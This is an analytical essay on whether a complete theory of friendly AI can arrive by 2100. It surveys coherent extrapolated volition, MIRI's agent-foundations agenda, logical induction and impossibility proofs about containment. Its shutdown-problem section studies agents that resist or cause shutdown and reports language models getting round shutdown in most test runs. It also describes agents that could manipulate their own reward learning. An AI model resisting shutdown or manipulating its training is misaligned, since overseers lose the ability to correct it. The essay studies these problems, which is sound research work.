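# Whether a complete theory of friendly AI can be expected by 2100, and whether to attempt it if not

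## What would count as a complete, implementable theory of friendly AI?

Friendly AI is a superintelligent system whose actions reliably serve human good. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody has yet built one. People who worry about superintelligence expect it to reshape the world to suit whatever goals it has, and they think those goals will be good for humanity only if the designers know how to make them so. A theory of friendly AI is that knowledge, stated precisely enough to build from. Most researchers now prefer the term "aligned superintelligence" to "friendly AI", where "alignment" is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend.

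According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, the older name, "friendly AI", was coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). By 2013 a leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed the idea. Between 2008 and 2013 people on the forums Overcoming Bias and LessWrong argued over whether anyone would finish the theory in time and what to do if nobody could. Judging whether it can be finished requires knowing what finishing it would involve.

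### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from May of that year, defines friendly AI as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. A month later, Yudkowsky (2001) set stricter requirements in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. His definition covered every AI able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including those far beyond the human level, so he ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He was also cautious in the way engineers are. Someone designing a toll bridge cautiously assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, whereas someone forecasting its revenue cautiously assumes half. Yudkowsky likewise assumed that an AI would rewrite itself quickly, that it might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, and that the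 first version to do so must contain no error that people could not later undo.

Yudkowsky split the work of building friendly AI into three problems. Content is getting a particular decision right, acquisition is building an AI that can learn what friendliness is, and structure is building one that wants to learn it. He thought only the structural problem was unique to friendly AI. He expected programmers to make mistakes about content, and thought a system with the right structure would help find and fix them.

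Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His "volition", what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

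Agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, self-contradictory preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Steering the world towards one narrow future would need more agreement than ruling one out. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, a young system would call a programmer or shut itself down. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point (an "initial dynamic"), whose first task would be to work out what procedure humanity would want in its place. The programmers would therefore not have to settle ethics before launch, but they would still have to write a first procedure good enough for that task.

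Yudkowsky did not write that procedure. His essay has a placeholder, "something complicated", between the scan of Fred's brain and the statement of Fred's volition. He acknowledged that the remaining problems might be impossible or ill-defined, and that he might scrap the idea in 2005.

### Why he wanted understanding first

In late 2002 Yudkowsky looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have killed everyone. His younger self had argued carefully for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that this careful reasoning was worth very little, because someone who does not know the rules cannot estimate the penalty for not knowing them. He concludes that the only policy that would have saved him was "I will not proceed until I know positively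 that the ground is safe."

This rests on the claim that tests on a weak AI can give no warning of how it will fail once it is powerful. Suppose programmers reward an AI for making people smile. While the system is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so every test goes well. A far more powerful system could satisfy the same goal by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces, an example from the 2004 essay.

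In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2012) warned against choosing the wrong target and against assuming that a system will work outside the conditions of its tests. In a reply printed with the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen objected that this was like telling an investor to buy low and sell high. Engineers, he wrote, start from designs they have inherited and improve them through cycles of testing and refinement, so builders of friendly AI need to know where to begin. This seems right as a description of engineering, but it answers Yudkowsky's argument only if builders can survive their failed tests. The 2001 assumption about errors that nobody can undo rules that out, and much of the dispute about whether safety needs a full theory depends on that assumption.

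### The parts of the theory

The 2001 and 2004 divisions do not quite match. Progress is easier to judge if we split the theory into four parts: a target, a way to give the system that target, stability when the system changes itself, and grounds for confidence before launch.

Specifying the target means deciding whose values count and how to combine them. *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open problems posted on LessWrong with references up to 2011, describes several gaps. Human choices violate the axioms of utility theory, so there is no consistent ranking of outcomes to infer from them. Philosophers had shown that certain ways of extrapolating values fail, but had no algorithm that might plausibly succeed. It was also unclear who counts as human for this purpose and whether different people's values would converge.

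Even a perfect statement of the goal would not make a machine pursue it. A standard reinforcement learner, a program that learns to maximise a numerical reward, pursues the reward rather than what the reward was meant to represent. The LessWrong list therefore called for "value learners", agents that work out an initially unknown goal and then pursue it, and described Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper on the subject as only a first step.

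Stability is the requirement that the goal survive as the system grows. A goal refers to things in the system's picture of the world, so if the system replaces that picture with a better one, as physicists have done several times, the old goal may no longer refer to anything definite. An AI about to rewrite itself also has to trust the reasoning of its successor. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes that trust hard to justify because it limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. In 2004 Yudkowsky called keeping a goal fixed through self-modification "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", easier than choosing the goal and much easier than finding a form of goal that does not wipe out the species. By 2011 he was arguing that existing decision theories failed on this problem.

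The last part is confidence: before switching the system on, a builder needs some reason to believe the other three parts are right. Goertzel, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, saw two possibly insurmountable obstacles to proving an AI friendly. The proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, and it would need a formal definition of friendliness. The second obstacle is different in kind. Mathematicians can in principle prove that a program pursues a formally stated goal, but they cannot prove in the same sense that the goal captures human good, because human good is not itself formally stated. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, accepted this and said that the most anyone could hope for overall was "almost certainly correct". Another commenter there, Lara Foster, asked who would check the work and how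 anyone could vouch for the hardware, and a complete theory would need to answer those questions too.

### What "complete" and "implementable" add

A theory is complete when it covers all four parts. It is implementable when it is precise enough for real developers to build a system from it, and that system is cheap enough to run that it can compete with others. A design that costs a thousand times as much as its rivals, or that requires developers to discard everything they have, will probably never be built.

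AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, shows how a proposal can be precise and still impossible to run. The agent considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. No computer can do this calculation exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can determine which of them will ever finish. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, classes AIXI among "theoretical impractical agents". AIXI can be approximated, but even approximate inference in an unrestricted probabilistic network is intractable in the worst case. AIXI is also incomplete as a theory of friendliness, because someone else has to supply the reward.

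A proposal that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made in 2001 illustrates the opposite case. Programmers would train a simple machine to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into a more powerful learner as its basic values. People can build systems of this sort, but they cannot tell by inspecting the trained network what it has learned to value. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about an army network that was supposed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, although he noted in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that the story may be apocryphal. Hibbard replied that the analogy does not hold for reinforcement learning in general, and by 2004 he had moved to a design in which people's expressions of agreement correct the machine's idea of happiness. That would catch some errors but would not show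 which ones remained. Today's language models are similar in that they run, but their developers cannot derive from the training how a model will behave in every new situation.

### A ladder of weaker achievements

Forecasts about "solving alignment" often differ because the forecasters have different achievements in mind. Four are worth keeping apart.

| Achievement | What its discoverers could claim | What would still be missing |
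|---|---|---|
| Working technique | A method makes existing systems behave better in tests | Why it works, and when it will stop working |
| Bounded guarantee | A proof or strong argument that a stated kind of system stays within stated limits under stated conditions | Everything outside the conditions, which may include greater capability or self-modification |
| Theory in principle | All four parts solved for an idealised machine | A version that real computers can run |
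| Full theory | All four parts solved, in a form developers can afford to use | The building itself, and the developers' willingness to do it |

The order is rough. A theory in principle might arrive before any useful guarantee about real machines, and might help less.

Nesov thought the lower rungs had very little value if nobody reaches the top. Someone who has found the first 100 bits of a 150-bit key, he wrote, gains nothing by finding ten more at the last minute, since the key opens nothing until all 150 are right. But the last 50 bits leave about 10^15 possibilities, which a machine testing a billion a second would get through in 13 days. Partial knowledge of a key is therefore very useful to someone who may keep guessing, but useless to someone with a single guess. Nesov's analogy assumes a single guess, as Yudkowsky's reply to Allen would. Tim Tyler, another commenter, doubted the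 pass-or-fail picture and expected a range of outcomes, some better for people than others.

### The effective deadline

The deadline for a theory of friendly AI depends on when superintelligence arrives, and the year 2100 is only a convenient marker for the end of the century. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 and the theory in 2060, a prediction of a theory by 2100 would be correct, but the theory would come too late to be used. If superintelligence has not arrived by 2100, a theory finished in 2110 might still be in time. The effective deadline for a theory that is to be of use this century is therefore the arrival of superintelligence or the year 2100, whichever comes first. In practice it is somewhat earlier, because developers would need time to build from the theory.

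Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, pressed this point in September and October 2008 in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as first finding an extremely robust solution to friendliness and only then building a powerful AI. Legg objected that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the cautious group would not finish first. In a later comment he added that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg preferred to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it, because a machine that would probably kill everyone was better than one that almost certainly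 would.

Yudkowsky answered that friendliness restricts which AI designs are acceptable in the first place, rather than being a module to add to one, so research on it is already research on AI. As for the race, he said that being short of time does not make the problem any easier, and compared it to a sheer blank wall. Nesov agreed with Legg that thinking about AI designs might yield insights, and he would have launched a plan with a known 1% chance of success if the alternative were near-certain doom. But he objected that people who talked of maximising the chances had no grounds for believing they had even a 1% chance.

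None of this rebuts Legg's estimate of the timing. Yudkowsky had conceded most of it in 2004, when he wrote that growing computer power lowers the skill needed to build a dangerous AI but doesn't help anyone build a friendly one. He still hoped that anyone skilled enough to build a superintelligence would see the danger and slow down. William Quixote, a later commenter, doubted this because skilled people can have other values or work for institutions that push them to continue. Companies have since built much more capable systems without a complete theory of friendly AI. This supports Quixote's doubt so far, though none of those systems is a superintelligence. The outlook is very bad if Legg was right about the timing and Yudkowsky was right about the wall, but that conclusion depends on both claims.

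### Three propositions

It is easy to slide between three predictions in this debate:

1. A complete, implementable theory exists by 2100.
2. Such a theory exists before superintelligence, early enough for its builders to use.
3. Superintelligence turns out well for humanity.

The first proposition can be true and the second false if the theory comes too late, possibly written by a superintelligence. The second can be true and the third false if developers ignore the theory or misapply it. The third can be true without the other two, through luck or a combination of partial measures. A theory pessimist is someone highly confident that the first proposition is false, which doesn't commit them to any view about catastrophe.

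Suppose that superintelligence does arrive. Write T for the second proposition and W for the third. Then

P(W) = P(W given T) × P(T) + P(W given not T) × (1 − P(T)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theory has a 5% chance of arriving in time and that a good outcome is 90% likely with one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 52% if the chance without a theory is 50%, but only about 6% if the chance without one is 2%. Two people can therefore agree that a theory has only a 5% chance of arriving in time and still differ by a factor of about eight on the chance of a good outcome.

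## How much of the theory exists?

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists six missing pieces of the theory: world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, reasoning about smarter successors, tolerance of the designers' errors, and the specification of values. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because plenty of people were already working on it.

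Soares and Fallenstein used an analogy with chess to argue for doing theory first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible continuations. No computer can search that tree, but programmers can use the ideal player to understand what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similarly exact statement of the problem of general intelligence, and then an explanation of why a practical system solves it. They accepted that the explanation would have to wait until practical designs existed, so even completing their agenda would not have produced an implementable theory.

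### World models and decisions

Ray Solomonoff described the standard idealised predictor in 1964. It predicts the next bit of a sequence by weighting programs as AIXI does. Unlike this predictor, a real machine is part of the world it predicts and runs on hardware that it can alter. Soares and Fallenstein asked which possible worlds contain a given machine and how the machine should weigh them, but they had no answer.

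They illustrated the danger of drawing a tidy boundary around a system with an experiment from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had an evolutionary algorithm design an oscillator, and the resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that design.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes a new framework for the boundary problem, Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", in which the line between agent and environment depends on how one divides up a situation. Researchers can state the question better with this framework, but it doesn't specify which worlds a machine should consider.

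Decision theory has a similar gap. Suppose a program plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A program that uses standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed. Defecting then always earns one point more, so both players defect and get 1. But the copy is bound to make the same move, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each. To reason correctly, the program has to work out what the copy would do if the program made a move that it will not in fact make, and there is no accepted theory of such "logical counterfactuals". If the other player matches the program's move only 98% of the time, cooperating gives 1.96 points on average and defecting 1.04. This calculation assumes that the other player's move would change with the program's, and nobody has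 a general rule for when that assumption is legitimate.

There are proofs for special cases. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove facts about the opponent, without letting a defector exploit them. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* announced a paper by Andrew Critch that extends the underlying logic to reasoners with limited resources. These results cover games between programs that can inspect one another, and are far from a general theory of good decisions.

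### Logical induction

The agenda's most complete result concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that reasoning alone could settle. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for it. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability then require a reasoner to be as sure of the digit as of the sum, although no real reasoner is.

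*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence of a formal language pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow theorem prover publishes results day by day. Traders bet against the market using any strategy computable in polynomial time (roughly, without the running time growing too fast as the days go by). The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

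Suppose the market prices a sentence at 40 cents and its negation also at 40 cents. A trader who buys one share of each pays 80 cents and is certain to collect $1, even without knowing what the sentence means. If the market kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must stop making it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that many other good habits follow from the same requirement:

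- The prices settle down, and in the limit they are logically consistent.
- If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even when its proof is far too long for anyone to have found by then.
- If the digits of π have no pattern that an efficient trader can find, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- The reasoner comes to know its own current beliefs, and trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones, without falling into the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

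The algorithm has 12 of the 17 properties that earlier writers had asked for. It lacks three others. It cannot become certain of a general law once every instance has come up true, because that is incompatible with properties it does have. It also does not run efficiently or concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. It is unclear whether it has the remaining two properties.

The algorithm has two parts. The first pools all possible traders into one fund, giving later traders and larger budgets less weight so that the total stays finite. The second examines the fund's strategy for day n and looks for prices at which the fund can gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because traders must change their bets smoothly as prices change. The fund's winnings can therefore never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. No single trader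 can make unlimited profits either, because the fund holds a fixed share in each trader's strategy and would make unlimited profits too.

The algorithm finds those prices by brute force, going through possible lists of prices one by one and checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences being traded. With 100 sentences there are 2^100 combinations, about 10^30. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would need roughly 40 trillion years for a single list.

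A second limit applies to every logical inductor, and a cleverer search would not remove it. No program can calculate in advance how long the price of each theorem will take to come close to $1. If one could, anyone could find out whether a sentence is provable by watching its price after the calculated number of days, and logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for every sentence.

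Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare the work with Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run but which uses the same basic method as many practical predictors. That comparison is a fair defence of logical induction as theory. But the theory describes, in principle, only one component of a friendly AI, which has no goals and makes no decisions.

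### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI that designs a better AI can't check in advance everything its successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general terms, but Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this. Soares and Fallenstein cite partial solutions in toy models and early evidence that the obstacle also arises in reasoning with probabilities.

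Logical induction avoids part of this problem, because a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs. But those beliefs come from the same process running for longer. The result does not address the harder problem of trusting a successor that has a new design and represents its goals in new ways.

### The shutdown problem

Designers who expect to make mistakes want a system that lets them correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist. The simplest case is an off switch. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the task as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

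A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent values continuing its work at 10 units. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can give up 1 unit to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its choice depends on the value its designers assigned to shutdown.

| Value of being shut down | Leave the button alone | Pay to prevent pressing | Pay to cause pressing | Best choice |
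|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 | Prevent |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leave alone |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 13.5 | Cause |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the value of shutdown is between 7.5 and 12.5, close to the value of carrying on. If it then finds a way to make its work worth 20, a shutdown value of 10 is too low and it blocks the button again.

Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" adjusts the value automatically. *Utility indifference*, a page on LessWrong, gives the formula: when the button is pressed, the agent receives a compensating term

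θ = (the most it could expect under its normal goal) − (the most it can expect under its shutdown goal).

If shutdown is worth 0 in the example, then θ is 10 and the agent counts a shutdown as 0 + 10 = 10. Leaving the button alone gives 10, and tampering in either direction gives 9. If the agent's work becomes worth 20, θ rises to 20 and the agent still has no reason to tamper.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds a further requirement that the agent should want to keep the shutdown button working. Indifference does not provide that. Suppose the agent could strip the button's wiring and use it for something worth 1 unit. It expects 10 units whether or not the button works, so it takes the wiring and gets 11. *Human Control* (2023), a formal study of shutdown, identifies the same gap. It also counts a system as shut down only when any subagents it has created have stopped too, and an indifferent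 agent has no reason to build subagents that stop.

The agent has no reason to make a shutdown safe, either. Suppose stopping mid-job would do damage, so that a shutdown scores −5 on the shutdown goal, and the agent could avoid the damage by spending 1 unit beforehand. If it does nothing, θ rises to 15 and a shutdown still counts as −5 + 15 = 10. The compensation cancels the harm, so the agent saves its unit. The LessWrong page reports an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein that this version is flawed, and warns that θ contains the shutdown goal with a minus sign.

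Later work has produced firmer guarantees inside formal models. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to utility-maximising agents of any capability, and proves that the layer works in a detailed model of agents that can reason about preserving their goals. The layer requires an agent whose goals are written down as a utility function, and companies train today's language models without writing one into them.

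Thornley's theorems show how general the difficulty is. The first uses six assumptions. The agent's preferences between two options are transitive and do not depend on what else is on offer. The agent prefers a higher chance of a better result, and does not care about swaps between results it ranks equally. It plans by working backwards from its own future choices, and does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects from being off. Another result is that a more patient agent will give up more to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit a day and values each day at 90% of the day before. Its future is worth 10 units, and it would give up as many as 4 to cut the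 chance of shutdown by 40 percentage points. If it values each day at 99% of the day before, its future is worth 100 units and it would give up as many as 40.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that these agents have not been asked to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences would care whether it had defied one. Researchers use the same idea in "assistance games", where a machine tries to satisfy human preferences it does not fully know. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of such a game. Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that an AI would resist an urgent request. But his reply works only for an agent that already cares, at least roughly, about what people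 want, and corrigibility was supposed to protect the designers if they failed to build such an agent.

Thornley's own solution drops an assumption that most theorists make without noticing. His agents have preferences between two histories only if the histories are equally long, so they prefer neither longer nor shorter lives. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where an agent moves around collecting coins and can press a button to gain more time. Thorstad reports that the agents chose almost at random between short and long games and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each.

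If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 2, an ordinary agent takes the long game and gets 2, while the neutral agent averages 1.5. If the long game offers 100 coins, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. Yet the neutral agent still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare it only with the best result for the same length of game. Thorstad calls the neutral agent's loss a safety tax. It would be largest on long projects, for which developers most want autonomous agents, so it is doubtful that a system built this way could compete.

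There is some evidence of the problem in real systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiment Thorstad describes, gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Clearer instructions therefore work for these models on this task, but they may not work for other models or tasks. Researchers are still building ways to measure the problem. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) turns recordings of AI agents at work into tests of whether they stop when told to.

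### Specifying values

The sixth topic has progressed least. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that anyone could write down human intentions in full, and proposed that machines learn them from examples. To avoid failures like the smiley faces, they wanted a method for finding questions the training set leaves open, such as whether the smiling figures have to be people, so that the machine could ask.

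They also wanted a model of the human operator that could be made arbitrarily accurate and from which a machine could extract preferences. Existing methods assumed that the operator was maximising some reward, and the difficulty with inconsistent human choices described in section 1 also applies to them. They classed the question of what to do when the operators themselves are unsure what is right as a philosophical problem, with little yet for engineers to work on.

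In 2020 Armstrong and three DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, analysed a narrower danger, that an agent which learns its reward as it acts could manipulate the learning process. According to MIRI, they showed how this can happen and under what conditions it cannot. Their result does not specify what the agent should learn.

### MIRI's verdict in 2020

In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a new and mostly unpublished line of research, which sought practical foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks. In December 2020 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the field or the underlying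 theory. They stopped partly because they thought they were moving too slowly for the time that remained before general AI. MIRI later turned towards policy.

This verdict concerns the 2017 project. The 2014 topics were a separate line of work, and in the same update MIRI named Cartesian frames and another piece of pure theory as its most interesting public work of the year. The 2017 project was also not a large effort, since MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 on all its work, including moving its staff during the pandemic. The project's failure is still significant evidence for the theory pessimist, because people who believed in the theory were trying to turn it into something buildable. Outsiders can't judge how close they came, since MIRI did not publish most of the work.

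### Programmes still running

The other piece of theory that MIRI named was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. It is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to build a mathematical theory of learning agents and derive alignment methods from it. Infra-Bayesianism deals with an agent whose hypotheses are all false because the world is too complicated for it to represent. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0, while the odd-numbered bits follow a process too complex for the agent to model. An infra-Bayesian agent can adopt the partial hypothesis "the even bits are 0", which stands for the set of all probability distributions that fit it. It then chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across that set, so it would bet on the even bits and not on the odd ones.

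*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves limits on how much reward such a learner loses while learning. It works out two simple settings in detail: a repeated choice among gambles whose payoffs follow a linear rule, and reinforcement learning in a world small enough to list state by state. It does not address how much computation the learner needs. A usable version would need fast algorithms for much larger worlds and a way to express human values in the same framework.

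The Alignment Research Center tries to understand the kind of neural networks that companies actually train. Proving anything about a large network is usually hopeless, so in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed "heuristic arguments", which resemble proofs but may assume that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two internal signals fire together, and each fires on one input in a thousand. If the signals are assumed to be unrelated, the estimated chance of danger is one in a million per input. Ten thousand random tests would miss a failure that rare 99% of the time. If an analyst then finds a third signal that triggers both, the estimate goes up.

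Christiano and his colleagues had informal examples of such reasoning from mathematics, but no general rule for which heuristic arguments to accept. The Center has since adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its internal structure at least as accurately as random testing could with the same computing. In early 2026 it published a set of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters (adjustable numbers) to test such methods. Leading language models have many billions of parameters.

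"Guaranteed safe AI" aims more directly at confidence before launch. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues ask for three components: a world model that predicts what an AI system's actions will cause, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model, or at least reliably bounds the probability that it doesn't. If the verifier shows that harm has a probability of at most ε in the model, and the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than δ, then the real probability of harm is at most ε + δ. So if the model could be wrong by a percentage point, a proof that harm is less likely than one in a million in the model only guarantees that its real probability is below about 1%.

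Yoshua Bengio and colleagues address part of this gap in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They prove bounds on the chance of harm by searching for the most alarming hypothesis that is still plausible given the data. The bounds assume that the truth is among the hypotheses considered, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism is designed to avoid. For a narrow system such as a power-grid controller, engineers may be able to write both the model and the specification. For a superintelligence acting freely in the world, the model would have to cover human society, and the specification would have to define harm to people, which again raises the problem of specifying values.

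### The parts compared

The existing parts of the theory do not yet fit together. Holtman's safety layer needs a utility function, which a logical inductor doesn't have, and AI companies build neither kind of system. The table places each topic on the ladder of achievements described earlier. The last row covers the confidence a builder needs before launch, which the 2014 agenda did not list as a separate topic.

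| Part | Best results | Highest achievement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models | Prediction by an agent outside its world; learning from partial hypotheses | Bounded guarantee, in small worlds | An agent that is part of its world; goals that survive a change of world model |
| Decision theory | Cooperation between programs that read each other's code | Bounded guarantee, in simple games | A general theory of logical counterfactuals |
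| Logical uncertainty | Logical induction | Theory in principle | An efficient version that can choose what to think about |
| Trust in successors | Self-trust in logical inductors; toy models | Bounded guarantee | Trust in a successor with a different design |
| Tolerance of error | Utility indifference; Holtman's layer; agents neutral about length of life | Bounded guarantee, in formal models | Reasons to preserve the switch and shut down safely; a low cost in performance |
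| Specifying values | Conditions under which an agent cannot manipulate its own learning | Bounded guarantee, for the learning process only | A target worth learning, and a way to extract it from people |
| Confidence before launch | Heuristic arguments; bounds on harm under uncertainty | Bounded guarantee, in toy problems | Methods that work on large networks; a trustworthy world model; a definition of harm |

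## Do impossibility proofs rule the theory out?

The missing parts of the theory may be hard to find, or they may not exist. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that something doesn't exist, as they did for a method of squaring the circle with ruler and compass, and several researchers now claim similar results about AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 40 impossibility claims from logic, economics, control theory and computer science, and marks several of them as unproved or as proved only under narrow conditions. One of the listed claims is Yampolskiy's own argument that people cannot control an intelligence superior to theirs. It concerns a machine that takes every order literally, and depends on self-contradictory orders such as "disobey this order". Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof would show that nobody can perfectly control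 another person, or even themselves.

It therefore matters what each proof assumes, and whether a theory of friendly AI needs the thing that the proof forbids.

### No program can judge every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it predicted, so no such checker can exist.

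Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use Turing's result to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose someone has a harm checker. It reads any program and its input, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and ask whether T stops when given I.
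3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out some harmful action.
4. If T stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If T runs for ever, the new program never reaches the harmful action and is harmless.
5. Give the new program to the harm checker, without running it. The answer reveals whether T stops. Since this would work for every T and I, it would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. So there is no harm checker.

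The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to harm. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that if some programs have a certain property and others lack it, and the property concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written, then no checker can decide for every program whether it has that property. A checker can decide whether a program is under 100 lines long, but it can't decide for every program whether it will ever print the word "yes". *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to alignment. It supposes that someone has already written a "judge", a program that looks at an AI's input and output and returns true or false. Even then, no program can decide, for every AI, whether all its outputs will satisfy the judge.

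Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people cannot contain a superintelligence. They assume that it can simulate any program on any input, and that at least one action available to it harms people. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. The theorem rules out a guard that meets this definition, but it still allows a cautious one that stops every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a guard would never let a harmful program through, but it fails the definition because it also stops some harmless ones.

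Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods may work with a small error rate, and note that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety. They doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### One program with its own proof

The builders of a friendly AI need only one program that they know to be safe, not a way to judge every program, and they can choose one whose safety is easy to prove. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whose forum paper *Pessimism about AI Safety* argues for pessimism on other grounds, give the example of calculators. Engineers build reliable calculators even though no general method can decide whether any given program will always behave like one.

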